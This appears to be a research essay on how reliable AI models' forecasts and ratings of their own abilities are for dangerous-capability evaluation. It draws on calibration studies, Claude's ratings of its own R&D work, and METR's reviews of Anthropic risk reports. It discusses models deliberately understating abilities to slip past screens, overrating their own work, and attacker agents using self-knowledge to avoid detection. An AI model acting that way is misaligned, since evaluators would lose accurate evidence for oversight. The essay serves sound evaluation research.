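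Rates measured on coding tasks may be even less reliable for dangerous abilities. Developers train models to write code and to refuse to help with attacks, and a model may confuse refusing a task with being unable to do it. In the tests by Ezra and colleagues, nearly every model's main error was to predict that it would not answer questions it then answered. If a model rated 40% of its dangerous abilities below 0.3 instead of 11%, the screen would miss 12 of 30 such abilities. A model might also understate an ability deliberately, and a screen that relies on low ratings to rule out tests would then skip the ones that matter most.

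The coding results also come from one attempt per task with a standard set of tools. Testers looking for dangerous abilities want to know whether the model could do a task given better tools and many attempts. By that standard, the model would be able to do the task in some of the 43 apparent false alarms.

### Replacing a test that costs too much

If a model's forecasts are always too high by about the same amount, testers can measure the error on tasks that take few resources to run and subtract it from the forecasts for tasks that take more. This would have worked well for the three models that Suvarna and colleagues tested on command-line tasks. Subtracting the error from the easier set would have left their average forecasts on the harder set only 2 or 3 points too high.

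Correcting a model's stated confidence by the error measured on other tasks would have failed for the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty. A correction measured on school science would have left its confidence 16 points too high on MMLU. Tasks that are hard to test are often hard to test because they differ from the easy ones, for example by taking weeks or needing many people, so testers have little reason to expect the same error.

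A more elaborate correction can fix calibration and still give testers little new information. *Agentic Uncertainty* used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts ratings into success rates, on GPT-5.2-Codex's ratings of finished patches. This cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the ratings barely separated good patches from bad ones (AUROC 0.58), so most of the corrected ratings must lie close to the overall success rate of 35%. The testers already knew that rate, because they needed the results to fit the curve.

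People, the obvious alternative, also make mistakes. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models judged their chances on trivia and hand-drawn illustrations about as accurately as people did, or better. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who found that models' confidence on multiple-choice questions changes less with difficulty than people's does, which is a drawback for ranking.

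Results from other models often predict a model's abilities better than its self-reports do. In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, they predicted accuracy by exam subject far better than a model's own forecasts did. But the abilities that worry testers most in a new model are those that no earlier model had, and older results can't reveal them. If a model's self-reports suggest that it might have a new ability, it is therefore worth testing for, even if most such suggestions turn out to be wrong.

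### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Developers already use their own models' ratings for quantities that are hard to measure, partly because some tests have become too easy. The blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.

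Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from them, and grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then studied how each kind of task was done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge rated the degree of automation.

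The judge used a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human intervention. At AL4, the "AI-led" level, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The judge rated none of the work AL5 and more than 90% of it "AI collaboration" or higher.

Claude rated how much of the work it had already done, with records to consult, which should be easier than predicting whether it could succeed. The result also depends on how Anthropic chooses to use Claude. The company expects the numbers to shift if AI developers agree to slow down, and such an agreement could lower the share of work Claude leads without making it less capable.

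The 26% is sensitive to small errors by the judge, because roughly two thirds of the work sits at the collaborative level, just below "AI-led". Suppose the judge mistakenly promotes a share $e$ of collaborative work and makes no other errors. If the true share of AI-led work is $s$, and 90% of the work is collaborative or higher but none is fully autonomous, then

$$0.26 = s + e(0.9 - s)$$

The true share is 19% if the judge promotes one in ten collaborative tasks, and 5% if it promotes one in four. An overly strict judge would instead make the measured share too low.

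The February figure is some evidence that the judge did not often mislabel collaborative tasks as AI-led. If half of the work was already collaborative then, a judge that mislabeled one in ten of those tasks would have reported about 5% of the work as AI-led, but the estimate was below 1%. This assumes that the same judge rated both months in the same way. Borderline cases may also have become more common by August as Claude took over more of each task. The rise is therefore more convincing than the exact level. Having the people who did the work rate a random sample of tasks would show how often they disagree with the judge.

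Epoch AI's tests give a reason to make that check. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models rated their own output above better human work. Anthropic's judge had to decide who led a task rather than whose work was better, but a judge that overrates Claude's part in a shared task could still move that task up to "AI-led".

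The preference matters more when a model rates success. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymized conversations, including how successful Claude had been. If Claude's error were as large as Claude Opus 4.5's when it reviewed finished coding patches, the measured success rate would be more than double the true one. The error may be smaller here, because the conversations can contain evidence that a patch reviewer never sees, such as a user complaining that the code still doesn't work. Ratings like these are safer for comparing kinds of work than for stating a success rate, as long as the judge is about equally generous to each kind.

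Tests don't establish how capable a model is at real-world work either. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on the tasks from Epoch's own work.

### What outside reviewers relied on

METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

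In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key domain.

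METR gave little weight to the staff's answers in that survey, even though the staff were describing a tool they worked with. A model's statements about itself raise the same problems of framing and calibration. METR recommended a larger sample, but this would help less with a model, because asking one model the same question 1,000 times shows precisely what it usually answers, and that answer may still be wrong.

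METR relies more on what models do when they attempt tasks. In its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) used the report itself, the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), outside research, preliminary results from its own unreleased evaluations, and its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people.

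The next risk report appeared in August. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

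The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

Underestimating a model's ability is a serious mistake if limited capability is the main reason to think the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

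If a model usually overstates its abilities, its report that it can't do something is probably right, but that isn't enough for a safety argument. The model in the screening example overrates most of its failures, yet it still gives low ratings to three of its 30 abilities. If one of those three is dangerous, the safety argument fails.

It is also unclear whether models would overstate or understate a dangerous ability. The flattering shift that Blandfort and Pawar found made models predict better exam results and less bad behaviour for themselves. A model with this bias could overstate its skill at breaking into networks because the skill is impressive, or understate it because using it would be bad behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tested ability only with exam questions, so their results don't show which is more likely.

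The August report also has a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model's review of an argument is easier to use than its statement about an ability, because readers can check any flaw it points out. Its approval is weaker evidence, because a model that misjudges its own abilities could approve a report that contains the same mistake.

A model's answers about its abilities would deserve more weight if the developer also published how accurate the model's earlier answers were. Developers rarely do this, and without that record, readers of a system card can't tell whether the model's claims that it can't do a task are usually right.

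METR had much more access for its November assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. So evidence can support a conclusion of "low risk" and still be too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The same problem arises when a model-rated share could be 19% or 26% and the threshold lies between the two.

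More access did not remove the uncertainty. Much of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to read it. Anthropic redacted most of this evidence on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, so outside readers have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the case. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, who will monitor measures like the 26% estimate. The evaluators could then check Claude's ratings against the records.

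### Self-knowledge as a dangerous ability

Barkan and colleagues give a reason to test models' forecasts of their own success even if nobody uses them as evidence of other abilities. An agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection whenever an action fails, so it is more dangerous if it can predict which actions will fail. They think models' poor knowledge of their own abilities currently limits several kinds of risk from misaligned models, but warn that calibration could improve quickly. Training that teaches a coding assistant to hand over bugs it can't fix might also teach an attacker's agent to avoid actions that would expose it.

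Suppose an agent can choose among ten attacks, can carry out three of them, and gets caught if its first attempt fails. It has a 30% chance of succeeding if it chooses at random, but it always succeeds if it knows which three it can carry out. A capability test that scores each attack separately would give it 30% in both cases.
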